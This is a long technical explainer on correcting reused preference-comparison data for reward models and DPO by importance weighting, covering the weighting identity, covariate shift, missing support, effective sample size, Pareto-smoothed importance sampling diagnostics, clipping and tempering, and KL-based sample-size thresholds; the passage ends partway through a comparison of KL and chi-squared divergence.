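# Diagnosing unreliable importance weights when correcting preference data toward a target distribution

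## What does it mean to reweight preference data, and when is it valid?

Importance weighting estimates an average over one distribution using examples drawn from another. It weights each example by how much more or less likely that example is under the target distribution than under the one it came from. Developers of language models apply the method to preference data, which record which of two responses to the same prompt a person preferred. These data are expensive to collect, so developers reuse them, but the responses people compared often differ from those a new model has to judge or write. Weighting can correct for this difference without new labels. It fails when a few comparisons carry nearly all the weight and, less visibly, when the old comparisons contain nothing like the new responses.

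The labeled comparisons come from the source distribution, p_s. The model has to do well on the target distribution, p_t.

### What the comparisons train

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, two responses y1 and y2, and a label for the winner. The usual statistical model of the label is the Bradley–Terry model (1952), which gives each response a hidden score r and sets the probability that a judge picks y1 over y2 to σ(r1 − r2), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^−u). This probability is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when y1 leads by one point, and 88% when it leads by two. Since the probability depends only on the difference between scores, adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, as Lambert (2026) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

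A reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs such a score for a prompt and a response. Training lowers the loss −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), averaged over the pairs. Developers then use the scores to rank responses or to train a policy, which is a language model viewed as a probability distribution over responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the pairs. Its loss has the same form, with the score replaced by β log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), where π_θ is the policy in training, π_ref is a frozen reference model (usually the policy's starting point) and β is a constant. In either method, an importance weight can multiply the loss of each pair. This weight is separate from the ratio in DPO, which compares the policy with its reference model rather than the target distribution with the source.

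Creative writing offers a clear example of source and target distributions that differ. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on 43,827 pairs of stories that people had posted on Reddit, with upvotes as labels, and then used one of the models to rank stories by GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. *Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes using a judge trained in this way to compare model-written stories, with instructions that describe the responses as similar to those posted on Reddit. In both studies, the source is human-written text and the target is synthetic text, and neither set of comparisons came with importance weights.

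### The weighting identity

Let z stand for one whole comparison: prompt, both responses and label. The average loss on the target is a sum over all possible comparisons, and multiplying and dividing each term by p_s(z) gives

E_t[loss] = Σ p_t(z) loss(z) = Σ p_s(z) × [p_t(z)/p_s(z)] × loss(z) = E_s[w × loss].

The bracketed term is the density ratio, and the importance weight w equals it here. So averaging the loss over source examples, with each loss multiplied by its w, estimates the average loss on the target. In training, the weights give more influence to comparisons typical of the target. This matters only if no single setting of the model's parameters fits people's preferences everywhere.

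For preference pairs the ratio simplifies. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, considered a policy that drifts during training away from the model whose responses people had labeled. If a policy π writes both responses independently, the probability of a comparison is

p(x) × π(y1|x) × π(y2|x) × P(label | x, y1, y2).

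Divide the target version by the source version. The prompts come from the same pool, so p(x) cancels. People judge a given pair the same way in both, so the last factor cancels too. What remains is

w = [π_t(y1|x)/π_s(y1|x)] × [π_t(y2|x)/π_s(y2|x)].

The weight of a pair is the product of its two response ratios, so extreme ratios compound. If each response is 20 times as likely under the target, the pair has a weight of 400.

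Real data sets often break the assumption behind the product. Lambert reports that the preference data for Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 took every chosen response from a large model, Qwen 3 32B, and every rejected one from a small model, Qwen 3 0.6B. The denominator must then use a different model for each side, and the label depends only on which model wrote each response, not on a judgment of the particular pair. The Reddit pairs have a subtler problem, because Fein and colleagues kept a pair only if the upvote counts differed by at least 25% and the later story had the higher count. This filter is a sensible way to remove noise, but it depends on the label as well as the text, so a ratio of text probabilities cannot undo it.

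### Two ways to obtain a ratio

If both the source and the target are language models with known probabilities, one can compute the ratio directly. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the ratio for a response is the product of the token ratios, as *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out for a related use in fine-tuning. Small differences compound quickly, so if each of 300 tokens is 2% more likely under the target, the whole response is about 380 times as likely. The main limitation, according to Ackermann and colleagues, is that one must know the source policy's probability for every labeled response. That probability is not available when the source is a group of people, such as Reddit users writing stories.

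The other way needs only samples. Pool n_s source examples with n_t target examples and train a classifier to tell them apart. Let e be its predicted probability that an example comes from the target sample. By Bayes' rule, the odds e/(1 − e) equal the density ratio times n_t/n_s, the ratio of the sample sizes, and so

w = e/(1 − e) × n_s/n_t.

With 10,000 human-written examples, 2,000 synthetic ones and e = 0.8, the odds are 4 and the weight is 20. *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* (2026) derives the same formula and, as a precaution, fits the classifier on examples other than the ones it will weight. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) traces the idea to work by Qin in 1998 and by Bickel and colleagues in 2007. The formula needs accurate probabilities, especially near 1, where moving e from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies the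 weight by about ten.

### Same judgments, different text

The identity holds under two conditions. First, the source's support, meaning the set of examples to which it gives positive probability, must include the target's. Second, people's preference, given the prompt and both responses, must be the same in source and target. Statisticians call the shift covariate shift when the second condition holds and only the frequency of the inputs changes. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two hospitals whose patients differ in age and background, but where the same symptoms point to the same diagnosis.

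Weighting comparisons by their text requires source and target annotators to have the same preferences when shown the same pair of texts, and a change of annotators can break this requirement. Suppose 70% of Reddit readers prefer a story with a dark joke to a gentler one, but only 40% of paid crowd-workers do. A weight of 10 makes ten Reddit comparisons count as a hundred, but seventy of those still favor the joke, so no weight on the text can turn 70% into 40%. The correct weight must also be multiplied by the target probability of the label divided by its source probability (0.4/0.7 where the joke won, 0.6/0.3 where it lost). Calculating that ratio requires the crowd-workers' own judgments, which are the labels that weighting was meant to avoid collecting.

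Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, make a closely related point in terms of causal inference. One of the assumptions they list, unconfoundedness, concerns "who scores the texts and not their contents." Their example is a data set in which people rate answers to prompts they wrote themselves. Medical experts ask about niche topics and like the jargon-heavy answers they receive, while lay users mostly see and rate other answers. A reward model trained on the pooled ratings cannot separate the effect of jargon from the effect of the raters being experts. An analyst can estimate each group's preferences separately if the data record which group each rater belongs to and each group rated every type of text.

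In the Reddit case, Fein and colleagues' best reward model agreed with the upvotes on 78% of held-out pairs of human-written stories. For the synthetic stories, 46 crowd-workers compared the story the model ranked highest for each prompt with the one it ranked lowest, which should be an easy contrast. They chose the top-ranked story 57% of the time and the bottom-ranked one 41% of the time. Between the two tests, the stories changed from human-written to synthetic, the judges changed from Reddit users to crowd-workers, and the judging changed from an upvote in passing to a deliberate choice between two texts. Weighting addresses only the change in who or what wrote the stories, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the drop came from that change.

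### No support and too little support

Epidemiologists discuss missing support as a violation of positivity. Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, distinguish two kinds. In a strict lack of support (their deterministic violation), some kind of case in the target population could never receive the treatment, so no amount of data would reveal its outcome under that treatment. In a practical lack of support (their stochastic violation), such cases could receive the treatment, but none in the sample did. More data can fix a practical lack, at least when there are few kinds of case. A strict lack requires either a different question or assumptions that extend the estimate beyond the data.

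A sample alone does not show which problem one has, so telling them apart requires knowledge from outside the sample. In an illustration by Zivich and colleagues, one group has 15 treated members and no untreated ones. People in that group may always receive treatment, or each may have a 1% chance of going untreated, in which case a group of 15 would have no untreated members about 86% of the time.

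Language models end in a softmax, a function that gives every token, and therefore every string, a positive probability. Ackermann and colleagues conclude that the support condition holds for all such models, which is formally correct. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Stale but Stable*, add that it holds only "in exact arithmetic," and that top-k or top-p sampling, the common practice of drawing only from the most likely tokens, can break it. They turned off top-p sampling in their own experiments for this reason.

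Even with exact arithmetic and unrestricted sampling, the guarantee of nonzero probability is of little practical use. Suppose the source model gives a certain kind of response a total probability of one in a billion. The density ratio is finite and the identity is true, but a data set of 50,000 pairs has only about one chance in ten thousand of containing such a response, and weights can't correct for responses that are missing from the data. Zivich and colleagues discuss a similar case in medicine. Doctors sometimes give penicillin to allergic patients by mistake, so the probability is not zero, but Zivich and colleagues still count the support as structurally missing. Human-written source data, such as a Reddit archive, lacks even the formal guarantee because its responses were not sampled from a softmax.

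Individual strings can be rare without violating overlap. Any given 500-word story has a negligible probability under both distributions, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that text is so varied that most pairs are judged by at most one person. They replace overlap between texts with overlap between the features that affect people's judgments, such as length, tone or correctness. The source then needs to put usable probability on the kinds of response that make up the target.

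### Four kinds of response

A small invented example shows both failures. Every comparison pairs a new response with the same fixed reference answer, so each weight is a single ratio. People wrote the source responses, and a model writes the target ones. Responses come in four kinds, and a reward model has a given loss on each kind.

| Kind of response | p_s | p_t | Loss | Density ratio | Clipped at 10 | Tempered, power 0.5 |
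|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual reply | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| Plain explanation | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Polished essay | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.4 | 26 | 10 | 5.1 |
| Outline under headings | 0 | 0.20 | 0.5 | undefined | none | none |

The true average loss on the target is 0.35. The unweighted source average is 0.134, which is far too low because casual replies dominate it. Weighting by the density ratio gives 0.25. In a sample of 1,000 source responses, about 20 are polished essays, and they carry 65% of the total weight. A sample could easily contain 11 or 29 of them by chance, which would move the estimate to roughly 0.16 or 0.34.

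The outlines pose a different problem. They make up a fifth of the target, but no source example resembles them, so the estimate would be 0.25 whether the loss on them were 0 or 5. *Beyond IPS* (2026), which describes weighted reward models for advertising, states that in general the weighted loss targets the risk restricted to the support of the data that the old system logged.

Analysts rarely use raw ratios as they stand. Three modifications are common.

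- Self-normalization divides the weighted sum by the sum of the weights. The weights here average 0.8 over the source, because 20% of the target is missing, and the self-normalized estimate is 0.25/0.8 = 0.31. That is the exact average loss over the covered four-fifths of the target. It lies nearer to 0.35 only because the loss on outlines happens to be high.
- Clipping, also called truncation, replaces every weight above a limit by that limit. With a limit of 10, the essays' share of the weight falls from 65% to 42%, and the self-normalized estimate falls to 0.25.
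- Tempering, also called flattening, raises every weight to a power between 0 and 1. A power of 1 leaves the weights alone and a power of 0 makes them all equal. At 0.5 the essays keep 17% of the weight, and the self-normalized estimate is 0.18.

Clipping and tempering both stabilize the estimate by moving it back toward the unweighted source average, which the weights were meant to correct. Ackermann and colleagues used a tempering power of only 0.001 in their main language-model experiments, which would leave every weight in the table within half a percent of 1. Ratios for whole responses can be far larger than 26, so the same power can leave their weights further from 1.

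They combined tempering with a relative ratio, which divides the target probability by a mixture of the source and target probabilities. When the mixture is 10% target and 90% source, the ratio cannot exceed 10, and the essays' weight becomes 7.4. The relative ratio is defined even for the outlines, where it equals 10, but there are no labeled outlines to weight.

In ordinary preference data, both responses vary. Pairs of two polished essays make up 27% of the target pairs but only 0.04% of the source pairs, so their weight is 26 × 26 = 676. A data set of 1,000 pairs has about a two in three chance of containing none of them. There were 20 examples of polished essays when only one response varied, but there are too few pairs of them to use. More of the target also lacks support, since 36% of its pairs include at least one outline.

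### The reverse case

If we exchange the roles, so that the labels are on the model's responses and the target is human writing, casual replies get a weight of 5, plain explanations 2, polished essays about 0.04 and outlines 0. The largest weight is 5, and the weights average exactly 1. The correction could not work for a fifth of the target before, but it works now because every kind of writing in the target occurs in the source. The support condition only requires the source to cover the target, so the source can also contain any amount of material that the target lacks, although some labels will be wasted.

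Real human writing is more varied than the three rows of the table, and a model may rarely or never produce much of it, such as in-jokes, errors, and accounts of things that happened to the writer. The reverse case, where the source is a model and the target is human writing, can therefore have holes too. The ratio is also no easier to get. A classifier still has to estimate it, because human writing has no known probability, whether it is in the numerator or the denominator. But holes are easier to fill when the source is a model, because a developer can sample from it again with other prompts or looser settings and pay people to label the new outputs. The Reddit training stories date mostly from 2014 to 2022, and nobody can go back and ask the people who wrote them for a different kind.

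## How do statisticians detect heavy-tailed weights?

In the example with four kinds of response, 20 polished essays accounted for 65% of the total weight of 1,000 comparisons, and no weight exceeded 26. Weights for real text can be far larger, and the largest belong to the rarest examples. One sample may contain none of these examples and the next may contain two, so the weighted average jumps from sample to sample. Statisticians call such weights heavy-tailed. A sample rarely contains the largest possible weights, so an analyst has to make inferences about weights that are not in the data, and some common checks don't help with this.

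### A simple case of infinite variance

Take a positive number x that has an exponential distribution, with mean 1 under the target and mean 1/3 under the source. The densities are e^(−x) and 3e^(−3x), so the density ratio is w = e^(2x)/3. It exceeds t when x exceeds ln(3t)/2, and under the source this has probability

P(w > t) = (3t)^(−3/2), for t above 1/3.

When a tail falls like t^(−1/k), k is called the tail shape, and a larger k means a heavier tail. The mean exists if k is below 1, and the variance is finite only if k is below 1/2. Here k = 2/3, so the weights have a mean of exactly 1 but an infinite variance.

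*Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) uses this pair of distributions as a test case. An earlier version (Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry, 2017) describes 1 and 1/3 as rates, which are inverse means. If they were rates, the source would have a mean of 3 and the weights could never exceed 3.

In a sample of 1,000 draws from the source, about one draw has a weight above 33. In the long run, weights above 33 make up 10% of the total, so a tenth of the answer depends on roughly one example. The average weight falls below 1 in about two-thirds of samples, and in the others it is sometimes far above 1. With a million draws, 1% of the total still depends on about one example, so a thousand times more data reduces that share only tenfold.

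The central limit theorem applies to an average of n draws if their variance is finite. The error then shrinks like n^(−1/2) and is approximately normal, which justifies the usual interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side. Geweke showed in 1989 that the theorem holds for a weighted average if the weight and the weight times the averaged quantity both have finite variance. When k lies between 1/2 and 1, a generalized version of the theorem applies, in which the error shrinks like n^(k−1) and has a skewed, heavy-tailed distribution. In the example, the rate is n^(−1/3), so halving the error takes eight times as many draws instead of four.

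A sample gives no obvious sign that the underlying variance is infinite, because the sample variance is always finite. The documentation of Stan, a system for Bayesian statistics, shows this with 4,000 draws from a Student-t distribution with 1.5 degrees of freedom. That distribution has infinite variance, yet the draws have a standard deviation of 7.6, and the software reports a standard error of 0.13 for their mean. For a Cauchy distribution, which has no mean, it reports a mean of 0.33 with a standard error of 1.5.

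Importance weights with finite variance can be almost as unreliable as weights with infinite variance. Vehtari and colleagues took a normal target and a source with heavier tails, which guarantees bounded weights, and increased the number of dimensions from 1 to 1,024. By 128 dimensions, only a few of 10,000 draws had weights noticeably above zero. At 1,024 dimensions, the upper bound on the weights was about 2 × 10^77, so no realistic sample would come near it. Weights for long responses resemble this case because each is a product of hundreds of token ratios. Proving that they are bounded therefore does little to help predict how they behave in a data set of practical size.

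### Effective sample size

The most common check is the effective sample size (ESS), which goes back to a 1992 technical report by Kong. The ESS is the number of draws directly from the target that would give the same accuracy as the weighted sample. Let h be the quantity to be averaged, such as the loss on a comparison, and μ its target average. With n draws from the target, the plain average of h would have variance Var_t[h]/n. If the self-normalized estimate of μ from n source draws has variance V, the ESS is Var_t[h]/V.

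V is usually impossible to calculate, so Kong approximated it. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) reconstructed the whole derivation in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, including the last step, which they could not find in any published article. A slightly more compact version follows.

1. Ignore the bias of the self-normalized estimate, which shrinks faster than its random error.
2. Replace the ratio of two averages by a linear approximation. If the weights average 1, this gives V ≈ E_s[w²(h − μ)²]/n, which equals E_t[w(h − μ)²]/n.
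3. Treat w and (h − μ)² as unrelated under the target, so that the expectation splits into E_t[w] × Var_t[h].
4. Since E_t[w] = E_s[w²] = 1 + Var_s[w], the variance is V ≈ (1 + Var_s[w]) × Var_t[h]/n, and so ESS ≈ n/(1 + Var_s[w]).
5. Estimate the unknown moments from the sample, which gives ESS ≈ (Σw)²/Σw².

The third step removes h from the formula, with little justification. Kong, Liu and Wong conceded in 1994 that nothing guarantees that the term they dropped is small, but they liked that the formula did not involve h. For the four kinds of response, the formula gives an ESS of 47 from 1,000 comparisons. With the losses in that example, the approximation from the second step gives 91, because the loss on the heavily weighted essays is close to the target average. If the loss varied only between essays, the same weighted comparisons would be equivalent to 31 draws from the target.

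Elvira and colleagues also object that the formula always gives a value between 1 and n. The true ESS is zero when the variance is infinite, but in the exponential example the formula gives between 100 and 300 for a typical sample of 1,000 draws. The true ESS can also exceed n. This happened when they estimated the mean of a standard normal target from a somewhat wider source. The weighted estimate was more accurate than one from the same number of target draws, because the wider source put more draws where x is large, but the formula still gave less than n. A low value from the formula is therefore weaker evidence of failure than many people believe. In their tests with a source centered in the wrong place, however, the formula's value was too high, and increasingly so as the mismatch grew.

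An estimate can be useless even when the ESS is perfect. If source and target are identical, every weight is 1 and the ESS equals n. But if the aim is to estimate how often a standard normal variable lies more than four standard deviations from zero, only about 6% of samples of 1,000 draws would contain such a value, and the rest would give an estimate of zero. The same problem arises with preference data when a developer cares about a rare kind of response.

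The ESS formula uses only the weights, so it does not account for where the examples lie. Resampling draws examples in proportion to their weights and then gives them equal weight. Elvira and colleagues point out that the ESS then returns to n, even if the new sample is one example copied n times. For the same reason, the ESS cannot detect that a kind of response is missing from the source.

Clipping and tempering also raise the ESS, whether or not they improve the estimate. In the four-kind example, clipping at 10 raises the ESS from 47 to 110, and tempering with a power of 0.5 raises it to 470, but both move the self-normalized estimate further from the true value. Setting every weight to 1 would maximize the ESS without correcting the data.

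In *Clarifying Uncertainty Quantification in Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026), Dutta, Liu and Tang argue for reporting confidence intervals instead of the ESS when estimating how well a policy would perform from data that another policy collected. They note that estimates with the same normalized weights can have different error variances if the reward variance changes, and that the ESS has no clear meaning for methods that rely on a fitted model. Interval widths can be compared across methods, and simulations can measure coverage, the proportion of repeated samples in which the interval contains the true value.

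An interval is useful for reporting results because it depends on the losses as well as the weights. With normalized weights v_i = w_i/Σw, the usual squared standard error is Σ v_i²(h_i − μ̂)², where h_i are the losses and μ̂ is their weighted average. But this calculation uses the same sample as the estimate, so the interval will be too narrow if the sample misses the largest weights. Vehtari and colleagues cite Chatterjee and Diaconis's warning against judging importance sampling by a quantity that is itself an importance sampling estimate. An interval is therefore safer with a separate check of the weights' tail.

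### The largest weight and the shape of the tail

Chatterjee and Diaconis proposed accepting a sample if the largest weight's share of the total, max(w)/Σw, is below a limit such as 1%. In the exponential example, a typical sample of 1,000 has a share of about 4% and fails. The share is easy to explain and shows when one example dominates a sample, but it can miss a group of influential examples. The polished essays each carry only 3% of the weight but together carry most of it. The share also varies a lot between samples. According to Vehtari and colleagues, earlier work on power-law distributions found that the inverse of the share remains highly variable even in large samples.

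A more stable approach uses many large weights to estimate k. Hill's estimator, from 1975, takes the M largest weights, divides each by a threshold u just below them, and averages the logarithms:

k ≈ (1/M) Σ ln(w_i/u).

Hill's estimator works because the logarithm of a power-law variable has an exponential tail with mean k. In the exponential example, ln w equals 2x − ln 3, and the amount by which 2x exceeds any threshold has mean 2/3, which is k. A drawback is that the estimate is always positive, even for bounded weights, whose k is zero or negative.

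Early users turned such estimates into tests for finite variance, which requires k to be below 1/2. Vehtari and colleagues recount in the 2017 version that Monahan based such a test on Hill's estimator in 1993, and that Koopman and colleagues based theirs on a more flexible tail fitted by maximum likelihood in 2009. The result matters for the central limit theorem, but a yes or no discards useful information. Vehtari and colleagues found no sudden change in accuracy between simulations with k just below 1/2 and those with k just above it. Weights with k = 0.55 can give a usable estimate with some smoothing, while bounded weights can fail in many dimensions even though their variance is finite. Vehtari and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the estimated value, k-hat.

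### Pareto smoothing, step by step

Pareto smoothed importance sampling produces k-hat and also adjusts the largest weights. It relies on a result from extreme value theory: for most common distributions, the part above a high threshold u is close to a generalized Pareto distribution, for which

P(w > y, given w > u) = [1 + k(y − u)/σ]^(−1/k).

Here σ sets the scale and k the shape. The 2024 version of the method has five steps.

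1. Sort the n raw weights and take the M largest as the tail, where M is the smaller of 0.2n and 3√n, rounded down. The largest weight outside the tail becomes u.
2. Fit σ and k to the tail, using a fast method by Zhang and Stephens. Then pull k-hat slightly toward 0.5 by replacing it with (M × k-hat + 5)/(M + 10).
3. Replace the tail weights by evenly spaced quantiles of the fitted distribution. The weight ranked z from the bottom of the tail becomes the quantile at (z − 0.5)/M.
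4. Lower any new weight that exceeds the largest raw weight to that value.
5. Issue a warning if k-hat is above 1 − 1/log10(n) or above 0.7, whichever is smaller.

The adjustment in the second step matters mainly for small samples. With 100 draws, the tail has 20 weights, and the adjustment lowers a k-hat of 0.8 to 0.7. With 1,000 draws, the tail has 94 weights, and the adjustment lowers 0.8 only to 0.77.

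For the exponential example with 1,000 draws, the tail starts at a weight of about 1.6. If the fit recovers k = 2/3, the three largest weights become about 53, 25 and 18. About one in forty such samples contains a raw weight above 400, which smoothing would reduce to around 53. If the largest raw weight is only 30, the fourth step caps the largest smoothed weight at 30. The smoothed estimate has finite variance but some bias.

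The threshold for k-hat depends on the number of draws:

| Number of draws, n | Tail size, M | Highest acceptable k-hat |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 0.50 |
| 400 | 60 | 0.62 |
| 1,000 | 94 | 0.67 |
| 10,000 | 300 | 0.70 |
| 100,000 | 948 | 0.70 |

Without the limit of 0.7, the formula would allow a k-hat of up to 0.75 for 10,000 draws and 0.80 for 100,000. An estimate with a k-hat in that range may still be accurate, but above 0.7 the bias is larger than the random error, and the standard error no longer reflects how wrong the estimate is. A k-hat above 1 means the sample behaves as if the weights had no mean, although true density ratios always have one.

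Solving the formula for n gives a minimum sample size of 10^(1/(1−k)). The minimum is 100 draws at k = 0.5, about 2,200 at 0.7, 100,000 at 0.8 and ten billion at 0.9. Vehtari and colleagues describe the 10 in these formulas as an ad hoc choice that fits their simulations. The Stan documentation applies the rule to the Student-t draws with infinite variance. With 4,000 draws, k-hat is 0.69 and the minimum is about 1,700, so the smoothed mean is acceptable. With 400 draws, k-hat is 0.64, which is above the threshold of 0.62 for that sample size.

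k-hat describes the weights in the sample, and it can change as the sample grows. Vehtari and colleagues compared three pairs of normal and Student-t distributions whose weights have very different tails. With 100 draws, k-hat was 0.66, 0.66 and 0.64. With much larger samples, it settled at 0.66, 0.47 and −0.28. The error in these cases was on the cautious side. The opposite error is possible too, when very large weights are so rare that the sample contains none and the rest look harmless. Vehtari and colleagues mention a constructed example of this kind, with a discrete distribution, but report that they have not met the problem in practice except in very small samples. Preference data may be more exposed to it, since responses can fall into distinct kinds with very different weights, like the heavily weighted pairs of two polished essays that most samples of 1,000 pairs lack.

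### The weight times the loss

The weights can pass a tail check even when the estimate is unreliable, because the estimate averages the product of weight and loss. If the loss tends to be high where the weight is high, this product has a heavier tail than the weight alone. In the exponential example with 100,000 draws, Vehtari and colleagues found an average k-hat of 0.67 for the weights, 0.79 for the weights times x, and 0.93 for the weights times x². The same sample is adequate for checking that the weights average 1 but not for estimating the mean of x.

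This matters for reward models because their training loss has no upper limit. A model that is confidently wrong about an unfamiliar kind of response has a high loss where the target differs most from the source. Accuracy is easier to estimate because it is 0 or 1 for each pair, so multiplying the weights by it cannot make their upper tail heavier.

Vehtari and colleagues recommend computing k-hat for both tails of the product of the weights and the quantity being averaged, since some quantities can be negative, and keeping the larger value. The k-hat of the weights alone also matters because the self-normalized estimate divides by their sum, so the larger of these two results should determine whether the estimate is treated as reliable. They advise against smoothing the product in addition to the weights because doing so added bias in their experiments.

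### Smoothing compared with clipping

In 2008, Ionides proposed the simpler remedy of clipping every weight at √n times the average weight. The limit rises with the sample size, so the bias eventually disappears, and the estimate has finite variance as long as the weights have a finite mean. In the exponential example with 1,000 draws, the limit is about 32, and clipping there removes about 7% of the total weight on average. In the four-kind example, the limit would be about 25, much looser than the limit of 10 used there, and would leave the essays' weight of 26 nearly unchanged.

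Pareto smoothing and clipping have similar overall error until k reaches about 0.65, according to Vehtari and colleagues. Beyond that, the error of clipping grows faster. Its standard error also becomes unreliable sooner, from about k = 0.5, because bias already makes up much of the error. A single enormous weight can raise the average, and with it the clipping limit, so far that other large weights are not clipped. Smoothing is less sensitive to one extreme value because it fits the whole tail. Clipping did slightly better in only one of their examples, an exponential pair with k = 0.5 at intermediate sample sizes. The better reason to prefer Pareto smoothing is that it comes with k-hat, although an analyst who clips can still compute k-hat from the raw weights.

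### A test of the trust rules

In *When can we trust Bayesian cross-validation computation?* (November 2026), Vehtari and Bockting tested whether such checks identify wrong estimates in cross-validation, which measures how well a model predicts data left out of its fitting. Refitting the model for every omitted observation is slow, so importance weighting reuses parameter values drawn from the model fitted to all the data and gives more weight to those under which the omitted observation is unlikely.

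They chose 37 combinations of models and data sets. In 19 they left out single observations, and in 18 they left out whole groups, such as all measurements of one patient. For each combination, they ran the methods they were comparing up to 100 times, with 4,000 new random draws per run. They measured the errors in nats against more accurate reference values, most of which used draws from both the full and the refitted models. An error of 1 nat changes the predicted probability of the whole data set by a factor of about 2.7. A run with Pareto smoothing passed if its predicted error was below 1 nat and every k-hat was at most 0.7.

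Pareto smoothing had an error below 1 nat on 14 of 35 combinations, and the rule rejected the runs with large errors. The rule needed its k-hat condition to reject six combinations where the predicted error was below 1 nat but the actual error was between 1.1 and 3.4 nats. When k-hat was above 0.7, the formula for predicting bias usually gave a value 4 to 17 times too small. On one data set it predicted about 10 nats when the actual bias was 249. The error estimate therefore failed when the tail was heavy, which supports the argument against relying on an interval alone.

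The rule also rejected accurate estimates. Two combinations had typical errors of 0.5 and 0.33 nats, but only 1% and 11% of their runs passed. A high k-hat is therefore a reason to distrust an estimate, not proof that it is wrong. The pass rates do not measure how often the method fails in ordinary use, because Vehtari and Bockting deliberately selected difficult cases.

The failure was more serious when the inputs to the weights were wrong. For one model, Vehtari and Bockting replaced an exact integral with a standard approximation that was slightly off in nearly the same way for every group. The total was 22 nats too low, yet the largest k-hat was 0.44, the standard error matched the variation between runs, and every run passed. An error that all the draws share does not show up in the tail of the weights. A classifier that misestimates the density ratio could likewise produce well-behaved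 weights that correct toward the wrong distribution.

They also tested moment matching, a method for repairing weights with a high k-hat. It shifts the draws so that their plain average equals their weighted average, rescales them if necessary, and computes new weights. This often lowered k-hat below 0.7 without improving the estimate. On two data sets the bias fell from 61 to 1.3 nats and from 21 to 1.0, but on two others it rose from 3.3 to 3.9 and from 2.2 to 3.7. This is probably because the method chooses the shift using the same draws it then reweights. If the original weighted average is wrong, the draws move to the wrong place, where the new weights can look even. Using half the draws to choose the shift and the other half for the estimate removed this bias, but the random error grew so much that the total error did not fall.

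Vehtari and Bockting therefore suggest using moment matching only to check the original estimate. Even this check can accept inaccurate estimates. On one data set, 26 of the 35 runs that passed after matching had errors above 1 nat, although none of those errors exceeded 2.6 nats.

Written responses can't be shifted the way numbers can, but tempering the weights can cause a similar problem for preference data. Tempering raises the weights to a power a, which multiplies their tail shape k by a. In the exponential example, a power of 0.5 lowers k from 2/3 to 1/3, which passes every threshold in the table, and raises the ESS of 1,000 draws to about 750. But the weighted average of x then converges to 1/2 instead of the target mean of 1. An analyst should therefore compute k-hat and the ESS from the raw density ratios, before any clipping or tempering.

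## How many comparisons would an accurate correction need?

The ESS and k-hat describe weights that an analyst already has. A developer deciding whether an old data set is worth reweighting would like a forecast first. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average log density ratio over the target, offers one:

KL(p_t || p_s) = E_t[log(p_t/p_s)].

Divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. A divergence of 8 nats means that a typical target example is about e^8, or 3,000, times as likely under the target as under the source.

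### A threshold at exp(KL)

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, showed that roughly exp(KL) draws from the source are necessary and sufficient for an accurate estimate. With n = exp(KL + t) draws, the average absolute error is at most

C × [e^(−t/4) + 2√P_t(log w > KL + t/2)],

where C is the root mean square of the loss over the target. With only exp(KL − t) draws, the weights, whose true mean is 1, will probably average well below 1. Both results depend on the log ratio staying near its mean. If it typically strays by s nats, the theorem locates the threshold only to within a few multiples of s on the log scale.

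Typical target examples have a density ratio near exp(KL), so their total probability under the source is about exp(−KL), and it takes about exp(KL) draws to get one. A smaller sample consists almost entirely of examples that are unusual for the target. Self-normalization hides this because it makes the weights sum to 1 whatever is missing. To prove this, Chatterjee and Diaconis averaged a function that equals 1 when the log ratio is unusually low and 0 otherwise. Its average under the target is near 0, but the self-normalized estimate from too small a sample is almost always exactly 1.

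The threshold can be much too low when the log ratio does not stay near its mean, as with the four kinds of response. With the outlines included, the KL is infinite. Without them, it is 3.9 nats for a pair in which both responses vary, so the threshold is below 50 pairs. But 42% of the remaining target pairs consist of two polished essays, and most samples of 1,000 source pairs contain no such pair. The average log ratio is low only because the other target pairs have lower log ratios.

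The "necessary" half of the theorem concerns a worst-case loss, and some problems are easier. *Importance sampling for Bayesian inference* (2026) gives regularity conditions under which average errors stay small without an exponential number of draws, even though the KL grows in proportion to the number of dimensions. Estimating the frequency of a rare kind of response to within a small relative error is harder. Chatterjee and Diaconis showed that the relevant divergence is then between the source and the target restricted to that kind of response. If that kind makes up 1% of the target and its density ratios are otherwise typical, the restriction adds log 100, or 4.6 nats, to the divergence and multiplies the threshold by 100.

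### The trouble with the sample variance

Analysts often decide that a weighted estimate has converged when its estimated variance falls below some tolerance. Chatterjee and Diaconis proved that this test is flawed in principle. For any tolerance, there is a sample size by which the test will very probably have passed, and it is the same for every source, target and suitably scaled loss. The sample size needed for an accurate estimate has no such limit, so the test can pass while the estimate is still inaccurate. Their bound is about 10^303 draws for a tolerance of 0.1, which is too large to predict when the flaw will cause trouble in practice.

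In their example, the source is the number of heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin, and the target is the same count for a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The KL divergence is 8.2 nats, so the threshold is about 3,700 draws. They estimated the average weight, which is known to be 1, with up to a million draws. The estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small, even at sample sizes where the estimated average was badly wrong.

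### KL against chi-squared

The true variance of the weights is a different matter from its sample estimate. It equals the chi-squared divergence, χ² = E_s[w²] − 1, so the population ESS is n/(1 + χ²). KL and chi-squared summarize the same ratios:

- KL is the target average of log w.
- log(1 + χ²) is the log of the target average of w, which is never smaller and can be far larger.

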